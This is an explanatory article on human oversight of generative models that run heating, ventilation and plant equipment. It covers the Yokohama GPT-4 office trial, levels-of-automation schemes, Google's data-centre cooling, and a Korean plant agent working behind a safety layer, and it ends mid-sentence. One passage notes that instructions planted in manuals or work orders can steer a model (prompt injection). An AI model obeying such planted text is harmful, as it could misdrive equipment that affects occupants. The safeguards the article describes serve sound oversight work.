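# Human oversight of generative AI that monitors or controls physical devices

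## What happens when a generative model watches or runs physical devices?

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of data and use them to produce new text, images or program code. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, produce text. Most people use them in a chat window and read the output, but other software can also pass the output as commands to a heating system, a door lock or a pump. Those commands have physical effects, so somebody has to decide who may check, stop or undo them. These powers are together called human oversight.

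Most of the devices that generative models monitor or control are older than the models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Internet of Things Computing* (Mangione, Savaglio and Fortino, 2025) describes the Internet of Things (IoT) as a network of things that carry sensors, actuators and small computers and exchange data. Sensors measure things such as temperature, and actuators change things such as the position of a valve. Engineers who run plants and buildings use a related term, operational technology (OT), for the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, defines OT to include building management, fire control and door access as well as factory controls, so an ordinary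 office has plenty of it.

A setpoint is the value a controller is meant to maintain, such as 22 °C. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs fixed control logic for a machine or process. It repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs.

### One heating request, step by step

In early 2024 a Japanese research team let GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, choose the heating settings for a working office in Yokohama. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes a 322 m² room with seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people on an average day. On 5 February, someone near one of the units complained of feeling slightly cold.

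The complaint was a vote of −1 on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). Thermometers in the units measured the air temperature, and Bluetooth signals showed roughly where people were sitting. At this stage, a person only provides information, and the vote does not directly control any device.

Software then turned all of this into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt listed the temperature, current setting and estimated power use at each unit, the votes, and the outdoor conditions. It also included a record of earlier settings and how the room had felt two hours after each one. Its instructions were to act as the manager of the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), keep the room at its target, save energy, and stay within a range such as 18 to 26 °C. Whoever wrote those instructions in advance probably had more influence over the heating than anyone who later looked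 at a single setting.

The model output a setting for each unit. The researchers collected ten outputs and kept the most common one, which for the chilly area was 19 °C with the unit on. Human operators double-checked the settings.

An agent is a generative model connected to tools so that it can take several steps by itself. Its answer would more likely be a tool call, a structured message that names a function ("set temperature") and fills in its parameters ("area 6, 19 °C"). The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the model find and call tools automatically. An approval step, where the system must get a person's consent before it continues, fits naturally before the call runs. The protocol states that the server receiving the call *must* validate its inputs, but that there *should* be a human able to deny the call. "Should" marks a recommendation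 in standards documents, so a developer can follow the protocol without giving anyone the power to refuse.

Next, software writes the new setpoint to the controller. A building controller may receive competing instructions from a timer, a facility manager and a visiting technician. The OPC Foundation's *3.2 Terms used from BACnet standard* explains that BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, resolves such conflicts with 16 priority levels. The controller uses the value at the highest-priority level that has one. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) puts a manual operator's override at level 8 and an ordinary command, by default, at level 16, the lowest. So if the model writes 19 °C at level 16 and a technician writes 21 °C at level 8, the setpoint stays at 21 °C even if the model keeps sending its value. This protection works only if whoever connected the model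 gave it a low priority.

The last step is to confirm the change, using two kinds of reading. Reading the setpoint back from the controller shows that the command arrived. Only the thermometer or the next vote shows whether it helped. In Yokohama, the later votes from that area were −0.5 and then 0, and the unit switched off again. A person watching these readings can still step in, but by then the command has taken effect.

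The same loop can run without a person in it. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM on a simulated five-zone office. Every 15 minutes, the model receives the current readings, a description of how the zones and equipment connect, and the last ten steps of history. It returns heating and cooling setpoints for the next 75 minutes. The software checks their format and allowed range, then applies only the first 15 minutes' worth. If the answer fails the check, a conventional rule takes over at once, and the next prompt includes both the setpoints the model proposed and those actually applied. People chose the ranges and the fallback rule in advance, and they approve nothing afterwards.

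### The places a model can take

"The AI controls the heating" can mean several quite different arrangements.

The mildest use of a generative model is to describe data. In Yokohama, a second model, GPT-4V, used a coloured floor map to describe where the office was warm and where people sat. It got some local temperatures slightly wrong but found the hot and cold zones. Other systems answer questions about sensor records or translate a manufacturer's cryptic labels into readable ones.

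A model can also give advice that a person then follows or ignores. The trade publication TechTarget reports that industrial agents currently advise more than they run machines. They suggest which technician to send, which part to order, or when someone should take a second look.

Writing control code is different again, because the model finishes its work before the machine starts. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, rate this arrangement as having the strongest guarantees, since engineers can test the code, and sometimes prove properties of it, before it runs on any equipment. But they have to check for the right things. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies and warn of output that is "executable but wrong". Their example is a generated building simulation that runs without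 errors but produces believable numbers from the wrong floor areas or schedules. Control code that compiles could contain the same kind of mistake.

A model can also adjust the parameters of a conventional controller while it runs. Du and Chan write this as

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ)

where x is the measured state of the equipment, u is the command to the actuator, κ is the conventional controller, and θ stands for the settings that the model supplies. The controller may recompute u every few milliseconds. The model replaces θ every few seconds or minutes, and between updates the old value stays in force. Suppose the model's θ is off by an amount δ. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, its command is then off by at most L × δ, where L measures how strongly the controller reacts to a change in θ. A setpoint two degrees too low gives a steady room that is two degrees too cold, which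 is a nuisance but not a runaway heater. Du and Chan call the resulting stability argument a design template and not a theorem, because it holds only if the model's errors have a known bound, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

The Yokohama office belongs here. GPT-4 changed the target temperatures, and the units' own electronics did the heating.

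Finally, a model can command an actuator directly, so that its output sets a valve's position or moves a robot arm. There is no conventional controller in between to smooth out a bad output, and Du and Chan find the weakest guarantees in this group.

### From the field device to the business network

Engineers often draw a plant's equipment as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The levels below follow CISA's version and use an office heating system as an example.

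| Level | What sits there | In a heated office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, radiator valve |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | The controller for one zone |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operator screens | The heating operator's display |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including stored process data | Building-wide monitoring and records |
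| 4–5 | Business and company networks | Energy accounts, email, maintenance contracts |

According to CISA, predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, for instance to spot a failing pump from its vibration. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the lower levels.

That placement suits a model that describes or advises, because data can flow up to the model without a path back down. A model that changes setpoints needs a return path from a business network or cloud service to the levels where equipment operates. The Yokohama system worked this way, with prompts and predictions in the cloud and heating units in the building. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An operator who follows this advice strictly can use an LLM to monitor the plant but will struggle to let it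 control anything.

### How a model differs from a thermostat

The Yokohama team compared GPT-4 with an ordinary automatic mode that aims for 23 °C and starts heating or cooling if the temperature strays by 1.5 °C for three minutes. Anyone can read that rule and predict what the unit will do. A PLC program may be far longer, but it too produces the same outputs from the same inputs and internal state, so a tester can replay a fault until they find the cause.

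An LLM, by contrast, accepts instructions that nobody listed in advance, so no test can cover every input. Much of its appeal is that an occupant can type a complaint in ordinary words, and the prompt can combine it with weather, floor plans and old maintenance notes. But text that reaches the prompt from a manual or a work order can steer the output, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. Neubauer and colleagues found few designs that guard against it.

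The same input can also produce different outputs, because developers usually build some randomness into LLMs. In a preliminary test, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4 four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C, with a cooling target of 22 °C, and asked how far to open each air-conditioning valve. On a scale where −100 is the most cooling, it returned −30, −20, −60 and −20. The 19 °C room, already too cold, got more cooling than the 23 °C one. GPT-4 ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of the trials.

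GPT-4 is an old model now, and careful design greatly reduces the variation between runs. Bhatt and colleagues repeated the same simulated week five times using a newer OpenAI model with its randomness setting at zero. Energy use under ThermoLLM averaged 304.8 kWh, with a standard deviation of only 0.27 kWh. A rival design used the same model but had it summarise research literature before each decision. Its energy use averaged 335 kWh, with a standard deviation of 35.6 kWh. The spread seems to depend heavily on what goes into the prompt, so a buyer can't predict it from the model alone.

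Speed is also a limitation. A request took about 4.1 seconds in ThermoLLM and 6.2 in the rival design, even with the model's extended reasoning switched off. This delay hardly matters for office heating, but it rules the model out of any loop that has to correct a motor or a pressure within milliseconds, which is why Du and Chan keep a conventional controller in the inner loop.

Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, is the difference that is hardest to engineer away. A broken thermometer will also make a thermostat act on the wrong temperature, but the thermostat won't produce a fluent explanation of why that temperature is right. Neubauer and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that labelled equipment faults almost perfectly but gave incorrect reasons for them. Simple checks miss this sort of error. ThermoLLM's software had to fall back on the conventional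 rule in only 0.07% of cases, but its check covers format and range, and accepts any heating setpoint from 12 to 23.25 °C. If a model wrongly classified the office as empty, it could set the heating to 12 °C in January and still pass the check.

### Why a physical action is different

Physical effects take time. The air, walls and furniture in the Yokohama room warmed and cooled so slowly that the researchers changed settings only every two hours. Unlike a wrong entry in a spreadsheet, which is wrong immediately, a mistake made at ten o'clock may not be obvious until noon, and correcting it is just as slow.

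Some effects can't be reversed. Raising the setpoint again won't fix a pipe that froze and burst overnight. Digital actions can be permanent too, such as sending an email or leaking a password, but people can often restore software from a backup, which isn't possible with a damaged machine.

Physical actions also affect people who never used the system. CISA's examples are dams, wastewater treatment and traffic signals, where the people at risk may not know that a model is involved. The office has a milder version of this problem, because GPT-4 working without the floor map could switch off the heating in an occupied area when nobody there had sent a vote.

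### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in overseeing these systems. With a human *in* the loop, an action requires a person's approval, so a setpoint, for example, doesn't change until somebody presses "approve". With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody is watching in time to intervene, though somebody may review the logs later. Finer scales of automation exist, but these distinctions are enough to follow most of the argument.

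Neubauer and colleagues sort their 66 studies in a similar way. The two lower levels keep a human in the loop, either to make decisions using the model's advice or to review the model's output before it runs. At the next level, which includes four studies, the model issues commands in low-stakes matters such as comfort settings. The human is then on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anyone is watching. They found no studies at the top level, where the model issues commands with direct safety consequences, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human oversight.

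The labels for human oversight are hard to apply in practice. Neubauer and colleagues class the Yokohama office as human-in-the-loop. Sawada and colleagues write in one place that the AI determined the settings autonomously, in another that occupants could apply them at the thermostat, and in a third that operators double-checked them. These accounts give different people different roles, and a human is in the loop only if the system holds a command until someone approves it.

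## How has work been divided between people and automatic systems?

It was hard to tell who or what was setting the temperature in Yokohama, and engineers had the same difficulty with much older machines. Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists have been working out which parts of a job to give to people and which to automatic systems, a problem they call function allocation. Much of what researchers now propose for generative AI closely resembles ideas from that work.

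To compare the schemes, suppose an LLM manages the ventilation in an office. It reads carbon dioxide sensors, room bookings and complaints, and it can change fan speeds and move the dampers, the plates that let air into a duct. One afternoon a meeting room fills up and needs more air because the carbon dioxide is rising. Another day, smoke drifts over from a fire across the street. Closing the outdoor dampers keeps the smoke out, but the air inside slowly goes stale. Should the model decide what to do in both cases?

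### Fitts's list

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the best-known early answer, a 1951 report on air traffic control that he wrote with nine colleagues. Its list of 11 statements compares people with the machines of the day, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it in full. People appeared to be better at:

- detecting faint light or sound
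- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines appeared to be better at:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many things at once

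Read literally, the list means each function should go to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. A machine would hold the fan at its set speed, and a person would decide what to do about the smoke.

An LLM fits this list badly. It has abilities that Fitts's group put on the human side, since it can improvise, recall facts from a large store of text and make a sensible guess at what "stuffy near the printer" means. It is also worse than a cheap controller at some of the machine's tasks, as GPT-4's inconsistent valve settings and ThermoLLM's slow answers showed. A list for this office would need separate columns for the person, the LLM and the conventional controller.

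Neubauer and colleagues compare LLMs with conventional tools and find LLMs most useful when the main difficulty is interpreting scattered information, such as cryptic sensor names, manuals and operators' requests. For continuous control they prefer established methods such as model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the building to plan ahead. The LLM then explains what the controller did and suggests slow adjustments. They also cite a study of short-term energy forecasting in which a specialised model beat the LLM-based ones. They present these conclusions as a reading of current evidence that may change as the models improve.

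Fitts's group also cautioned that it could not foresee what machines would one day do. In 1962, Fitts described making the list as a trap he had fallen into and called the result "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The deeper problem, he argued, was that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could presumably build a machine to do it as well or better, so the human column lists only what we don't yet understand. The psychologist James Reason later described this as a paradox in which machines should get the tasks that someone can describe exactly and people get the rest. LLMs don't fit this division, because their developers train them on examples and never have to describe the task. A model can take over the interpretation of complaints although nobody has written down how to interpret them. More work can therefore be automated, but the engineer has no specification to test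 the result against.

Critics also say the list ignores tasks that both people and machines do well, or that neither does well. The smoke may be one that neither handles well, since an office manager could easily go a whole career without facing it. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple theory of how designers actually divide work, but think it is a mistake to follow it as a procedure. Practitioners seem to have used it that way, since a 1997 review found that it was still the most widely used method of function allocation.

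### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were interested in underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Fully autonomous robots for this work did not exist, and steering every movement by hand was slow and clumsy, so they needed names for the arrangements in between. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a shorter version, which looks like this for the crowded meeting room:

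| Level | What the computer does | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The manager notices the stuffy room and opens the damper |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The model lists every way to bring in more air |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The model lists the two it rates highest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The model suggests opening the damper to 60% |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The damper moves when the manager presses "approve" |
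| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The damper moves in ten minutes unless the manager objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The damper moves and the manager gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The manager has to look in the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The manager hears about it only if the model sends a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The manager's objections have no effect |

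The scale describes only who has authority, so a very good model can be at level 2 and a very bad one at level 10. An approval step corresponds to level 5. A human on the loop corresponds to level 6, or to level 7 if someone reads the messages in time.

Level 6 can suit ventilation because the air in a room changes slowly. Giving a person ten minutes to veto an action is realistic when a meeting room is getting stuffy, but if there is smoke at the air intake, most of the occupants' exposure could happen in that time.

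The scale also mixes different things. Levels 2 to 5 describe who chooses and who gives permission, while levels 7 to 9 describe what the computer reports afterwards. Moving from level 7 to level 8 removes a message without formally removing anyone's power to stop the fan, but a manager who never hears about a change is unlikely to reverse it.

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, for instance when the manager sets the minimum amount of outdoor air and the model adjusts the fans above that minimum. They trade control when one hands the task to the other, as when the model takes over for the night. A single level number can't distinguish sharing from trading, even though they need different safeguards. Trading requires a safe handover, and sharing requires a rule for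 handling conflicts between the person and the computer.

According to the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, the old argument about keeping people "in the loop" is about which level of automation to choose. The scale doesn't help with that choice, and critics have complained about this. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that the 1978 report was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and was never meant to guide design. That seems a fair defence of the report, but less so of anyone who has since treated a level from the table as a design.

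### Different levels for different parts of the job

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to guide design. They divided a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. To choose the levels, a designer first asks how the arrangement will affect the person's performance, including their workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what the system is doing and will do next). The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

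In the office, sensors can gather nearly all the information, the model can summarise it, and a motor can move the damper, since turning the plate by hand has little benefit. How far to automate the decision depends on the case. For the meeting room, a mistake does little harm, so high automation is easy to defend. For the smoke, a mistake may do serious harm and nobody knows how reliable the model is in such a rare event, so the same criteria favour leaving the decision to a person. The decision can be handled differently on the two afternoons while everything else stays automatic, which is a real improvement on setting a single level of automation for the whole building.

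The scheme also reveals influence that people would miss if they rated only how automated the final decision is. Suppose the manager approves every change but sees only the model's summary of the complaints. If the summary omits a report of a smell of smoke, the manager's approval does not protect anyone from that hazard.

LLMs make the four functions harder to keep apart because, by default, they give their analysis and decision together, as GPT-4 did in a single output in Yokohama. A designer who wants a person to decide has to split that output, for example by asking the model to assess the air first and propose a setting only later.

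The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set a stricter rule in its 2003 design standard. Designers may automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or performance. Taken literally, the rule would exclude a controller like ThermoLLM, which needs no human approval once it is running, and probably many ordinary ventilation systems too. It makes more sense for a cockpit, where the crew must be ready to take over within seconds, than for an office, where people don't want to manage the ventilation.

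### The objection that automation changes the work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the whole approach in 2002, rejecting the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses" (quoted in de Winter and Dodou). They argued that automating part of a job changes the rest of it, creating new tasks and new ways to fail, often ones the designers didn't expect. They advised developers to ask how to make automation a good team player instead of asking who does what.

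Once the model adjusts the office's dampers, the manager no longer has to, but somebody must keep the floor plan in the prompt up to date, read the model's explanations, notice when complaints stop arriving because a form is broken, and decide when to switch the model off. These tasks are new, so dividing up the manager's old job would not have assigned them to anyone. The manager may also lose the feel for the building that came from adjusting it every day. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned that automation may expand the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove.

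Defenders of function allocation reply that somebody still has to decide which functions to automate. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that researchers cannot abandon the question and expect engineers to take them seriously. They also cite Sheridan, who pointed out that nobody had defined human–machine cooperation in usable terms. De Winter and Dodou themselves object that theories of teamwork give no explicit answer about whether to automate a function, which also makes the theories hard to prove wrong.

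The two positions are closer than they sound. Two years before Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination. Their scheme at least tries to account for those effects, so the objection applies mainly to a literal reading of Fitts's list. And when an engineer connects an LLM to a damper, the software has to either allow or block the model's writes to it, which good teamwork doesn't settle. But the manager can't learn from even a complete list of permissions what new work the automation will create, and Dekker and Woods were right that designers tend to forget this.

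Experiments give the defenders some support by showing that it matters which function the computer takes. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people carry out a simulated control task under different divisions of labour. While the computer worked normally, people benefited most when it carried out the chosen actions. When it failed, the people it had been doing this for recovered less well. Having the person and the computer generate options together gave worse results than leaving that step to either alone.

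It is less clear whether such results carry over to real plants. Kaber himself later questioned the evidence behind the levels, in a paper that opened a special journal issue described in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed in their reply, writing that in studies of complex process control, human-factors models had been of little use in predicting how well people performed. The levels might predict performance better for an office ventilation system, which is far simpler than a large industrial plant, but that is a guess.

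### Google's data centres

Google moved a machine-learning system from advising on data-centre cooling to controlling it directly. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from the servers are much like the office's equipment, only larger. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. In July 2016 it announced that the system's recommendations, which human operators vetted and carried out, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

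The operators found that this arrangement took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know whether they could have the savings without making every change by hand. This is an example of what Dekker and Woods meant, since the system that was supposed to help the operators had given them another job.

In August 2018, DeepMind and Google announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that an AI system was now directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the sensor readings, predicts the effects of many possible combinations of actions, and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions before carrying them out.

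DeepMind and Google described several safeguards:

- The software estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks the chosen actions against limits that the operators have set, and the local control system then checks them again against limits of its own.
- If communication fails or something else goes wrong, conventional rules take over.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the conventional rules then resume smoothly.

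Energy savings rose from about 12% to around 30% over nine months as the system gathered more data. The engineers had restricted its operating range, accepting smaller savings for the sake of reliability. Savings also depend on the site and on what the AI replaces. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports that a related system saved about 9% and 13% in tests at two commercial facilities.

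Google went from roughly level 4 to level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale. The more interesting change is that the operators stopped approving individual actions but kept control of the boundaries, a role the scale doesn't include.

The system predicted the results of numerical settings and searched for the best ones. It was not generative AI, and it did not read complaints or produce text. Because it worked this way, it could calculate a confidence estimate for each action and use it to decide which to discard. An LLM can also generate a statement of confidence, but that statement needs to be checked against results before anyone relies on it. The limits, the second check at the site and the fallback rules don't depend on what kind of model sends the command, so an office could copy those more directly.

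### How generative AI took up the question

Oversight was not an obvious topic at first. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *The Internet of Things in the Era of Generative AI*, an early survey, listed seven challenges:

1. Few generative models for sensor data
2. Too little memory on the devices
3. Slow responses
4. Adapting a model to its surroundings and its user
5. A lack of agents that run on the devices themselves
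6. Privacy and security
7. Missing development tools and benchmarks

Human oversight is not among the seven problems. The omission is understandable, since one model the paper mentions took six seconds to produce a single token (a word or part of a word) on a small hobbyist computer. Still, solving all seven would give the office a fast, private and well-tested ventilation agent that nobody was assigned to supervise.

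In *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave people a larger part. A self-adaptive system is software that adjusts itself when its surroundings or goals change, through a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. These steps match the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens almost exactly. Li and colleagues put a human on the loop and suggested that LLMs could help this person by inferring preferences from feedback, explaining what the system is doing, and supporting joint work.

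Much of this would be useful in the office. The model could infer that people near the window dislike draughts, and show the manager the likely effect of a change beforehand. But Li and colleagues also count it as joint work when the LLM divides a task and assigns the parts to people or machines. The model would then be answering Fitts's question about which work should go to people and which to machines, while being a candidate for that work itself. If it classifies the smoke as routine, the manager may never get the chance to disagree.

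Other researchers disagree about what "human in the loop" means. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, keep roughly to the usual sense. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use it for nearly the opposite, a system where the AI makes the decisions and people supply corrections. They call a system "AI in the loop" when a person decides and the AI supports that person. A practical sign of "AI in the loop" is that the work would go on without the AI, as when the manager already ran the ventilation and now gets the AI's suggestions.

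How to test an AI depends on whether it makes decisions or supports someone. Accuracy is a natural measure for an AI that decides. For an AI that supports someone, Natarajan and colleagues want to measure its effect on the person and the final outcome by comparing results with and without it. For example, even perfect predictions of carbon dioxide levels would not improve the air in an office if the manager ignored them.

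They choose between the two by how well defined the task is. In a factory, they would automate the detection of known defects but leave people to design the quality strategy. In medicine, they would automate the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from patient data but leave the treatment plan to the physician. A missed diagnosis is serious, so they are clearly not dividing the work by how much is at stake.

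*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays. An operator directs the agent, a collaborator plans and works alongside it, and a consultant gives advice when the agent asks. An approver is needed only for risky steps or when the agent gets stuck, and an observer only watches but has an emergency stop. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can give a highly capable agent a low level of autonomy. In the office, the manager might be an observer for the meeting room and an approver for the outdoor dampers, in which case the level is set for each kind of action rather than for the agent as a whole.

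Neubauer and colleagues bring the stakes into the definition itself. Their four responsibility levels for LLMs in heating and ventilation are:

1. **Advisory, human decides.** The model recommends, and a person makes and carries out the decision.
2. **Generates, human reviews.** The model produces something such as code, a report or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before use.
3. **Autonomous, low risk.** The model issues commands without prior approval where little is at stake, as with comfort settings.
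4. **Autonomous, high risk.** The model issues commands with direct safety implications, such as emergency ventilation.

They want designers to choose one of these levels explicitly instead of ending up with whatever the software allows. The meeting room example is at the third level. If the model closes the outdoor dampers because of smoke, it is probably at the fourth.

Neubauer and colleagues define the fourth and top level by the absence of human *approval* in one place and by the absence of human *oversight* in another. A model that closes the dampers by itself while the manager watches would count as high-risk autonomy under the first definition but perhaps not under the second. A single reviewer assigned all 66 studies to levels, so it's unknown how often two reviewers would agree. The same command can also change level during an afternoon, because opening an outdoor damper is harmless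 until there is smoke outside. The definitions don't cover who or what has to notice that change.

### What decides the split

The schemes disagree less about the meeting room than about the reason for automating it. The smoke separates them more clearly.

| Scheme | Deciding factor | Who handles the smoke? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitts | Ability | A person, while people have better judgment |
| Sheridan and Verplank | None, since the scale only describes authority | The scale gives no answer |
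| Parasuraman and colleagues | Effect on the person, then reliability and cost of error | Probably a person, with automatic sensing and damper motors |
| Natarajan and colleagues | How well defined the task is | A person, with the AI in support |
| Feng and colleagues | The role that the designer gives the user | Whoever the designer chooses |
| Neubauer and colleagues | Stakes, together with who acts | A person, on current evidence |

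Ability is the least stable of these factors. A better model next year could make the smoke a job for the machine, but a mistake would be just as harmful. A designer can define roles clearly but still assign them badly. For a device that can hurt someone, it seems best to set a limit based on the stakes first, then use the model's ability to decide how much it may do below that limit.

Reversibility is not the main factor in any of the schemes, which is odd for physical equipment. It is easily confused with low stakes, and it can also mislead. Closing a damper looks reversible because the damper can reopen in under a minute, but reopening it does not help someone who has already breathed the smoke.

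## What have language models done when given control of real equipment?

There is little published evidence of language models running real equipment. Most researchers test their systems in a simulator, where a bad command does no damage, and only a few have let a model choose the settings of physical machines. The Yokohama office is the main source of measured energy savings. A low-humidity plant in South Korea provides a better record of what an agent does from one command to the next and what it reports afterwards.

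### Energy savings in the Yokohama office

Sawada and colleagues ran their trial from 15 January to 9 February 2024 and from 26 February to 8 March, about five and a half weeks. Neubauer and colleagues give 7.5 weeks, which includes the gap between the two periods. Thirty office workers took part. On different days, the heating ran in its ordinary automatic mode at a constant 23 °C, with GPT-4 controlling it from sensor readings and comfort votes, or with GPT-4 also receiving a description of the floor map.

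| How the heating ran | Average electricity use per day | Energy saving | Improvement in comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode at 23 °C | about 82 kWh | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 kWh | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 with floor map | about 54 kWh | 35.0% | 25.9% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published percentages and the 42.9 kWh. The comfort score measures discomfort, so lower is better. For each two-hour round, the researchers squared the vote from every area that sent one, averaged the squares and took the square root. Votes of −1, 0, +1 and −2 would give √(6/4), or about 1.2.

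Occupants voted but did not approve individual settings. People entered the settings by hand because the trial covered only part of the building, so GPT-4 never had write access to the heating. Sawada and colleagues don't report how many settings operators changed or rejected when double-checking them, so it's unclear whether the checks prevented anything.

Weather is an obvious confounder, since the researchers did not match the days by outdoor temperature. They adjusted for it afterwards with a regression:

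daily electricity use (kWh) = constant − 49.5 G − 38.2 M − 6.35 T + 0.72 N

G is 1 on days when GPT-4 ran without the map, M is 1 on days when it ran with the map, and each is 0 on all other days. T is the outdoor temperature in °C, and N is the number of people in the office. The equation accounts for about 90% of the variation in electricity use, and every effect except that of N is statistically significant. The adjusted saving of 49.5 kWh is larger than the raw difference of about 40 kWh, which suggests that GPT-4's days were, if anything, colder, and that mild weather did not produce the saving.

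The experiment covered few days, though. GPT-4 ran without the map on 13 days, which leaves at most 17 weekdays for the other two arrangements. Average use over the whole experiment was 54.1 kWh a day, much closer to GPT-4's figures than to the baseline's, so the baseline probably comes from only a few days.

A bigger problem is that the baseline was easy to beat. It aimed for 23 °C in every area all day, while GPT-4 often chose 19 or 20 °C and could switch units off. Lowering the target to 20 °C would also have saved energy, but the trial did not test that. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in another office where model predictive control cut heating and cooling energy by 40% without a language model.

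GPT-4 may have saved less with the map because it kept heating occupied areas that had sent no votes. On one day, when it was 1 °C outside, it left the heating on at 20 °C in such an area by the windows. The two versions have nearly the same comfort scores, but the score counts only areas that voted, so it misses anyone who was cold but didn't vote. Votes were also scarce in the early morning. Some of the extra saving without the map may therefore have come from underheating areas where people were present but hadn't voted.

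Running the system cost $3.62 a day, including the image model, and saved about 29 kWh. It therefore pays for itself when electricity costs more than about 13 cents per kWh, not counting sensors or the operators' time. Model prices have since fallen a great deal. Sawada and colleagues project further savings with some newer models, but they made those projections by replaying recorded data, without running the heating again.

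### Fourteen live runs at a Korean plant

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) went further and let an agent change setpoints itself. The plant, in Daejeon, supplies very dry air to a test chamber, like the systems that serve industrial dry rooms. A rotor filled with drying agent removes moisture, and a chiller, heaters and a humidifier adjust the air's temperature and humidity. A PLC controls the machines, which are commercial products, and several research groups use the plant every day.

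The agent could reach the plant only through a safety layer, which is fixed code between the model and the device that refuses commands outside set limits. It asked these questions in order:

1. Is this setpoint on the list allowed for the run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's absolute limits, the maximum step, the hourly and cumulative limits on change, and the waiting time between changes?

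If a command passed, the layer wrote the value to the controller and read it back. It recorded every command, including the ones it rejected.

In eight of the runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. The dew point is the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, and it is lower in drier air. The agent could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3% and 7%. In the other six runs, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C, using only the temperature of the supply air. Joo and Kim told the agent the goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn this by having requests refused. They used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) with about 750 billion parameters, and, for some dew-point runs, a closed model, gpt-5.6-sol.

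The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs took 15 to 21 minutes from the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs took 57 to 65 minutes. The two that missed had started on weekdays, when other users' experiments had left the chamber warm. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours. The other ended after 41 minutes, when the layer had rejected five commands in a row. These were easy tests, with one slow variable, one permitted setpoint and a target that the researchers had chosen to be within the plant's reach. An ordinary controller could probably have passed them, so the failed commands are more interesting than the success rate.

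Of the 61 commands that reached the safety layer, it refused 25:

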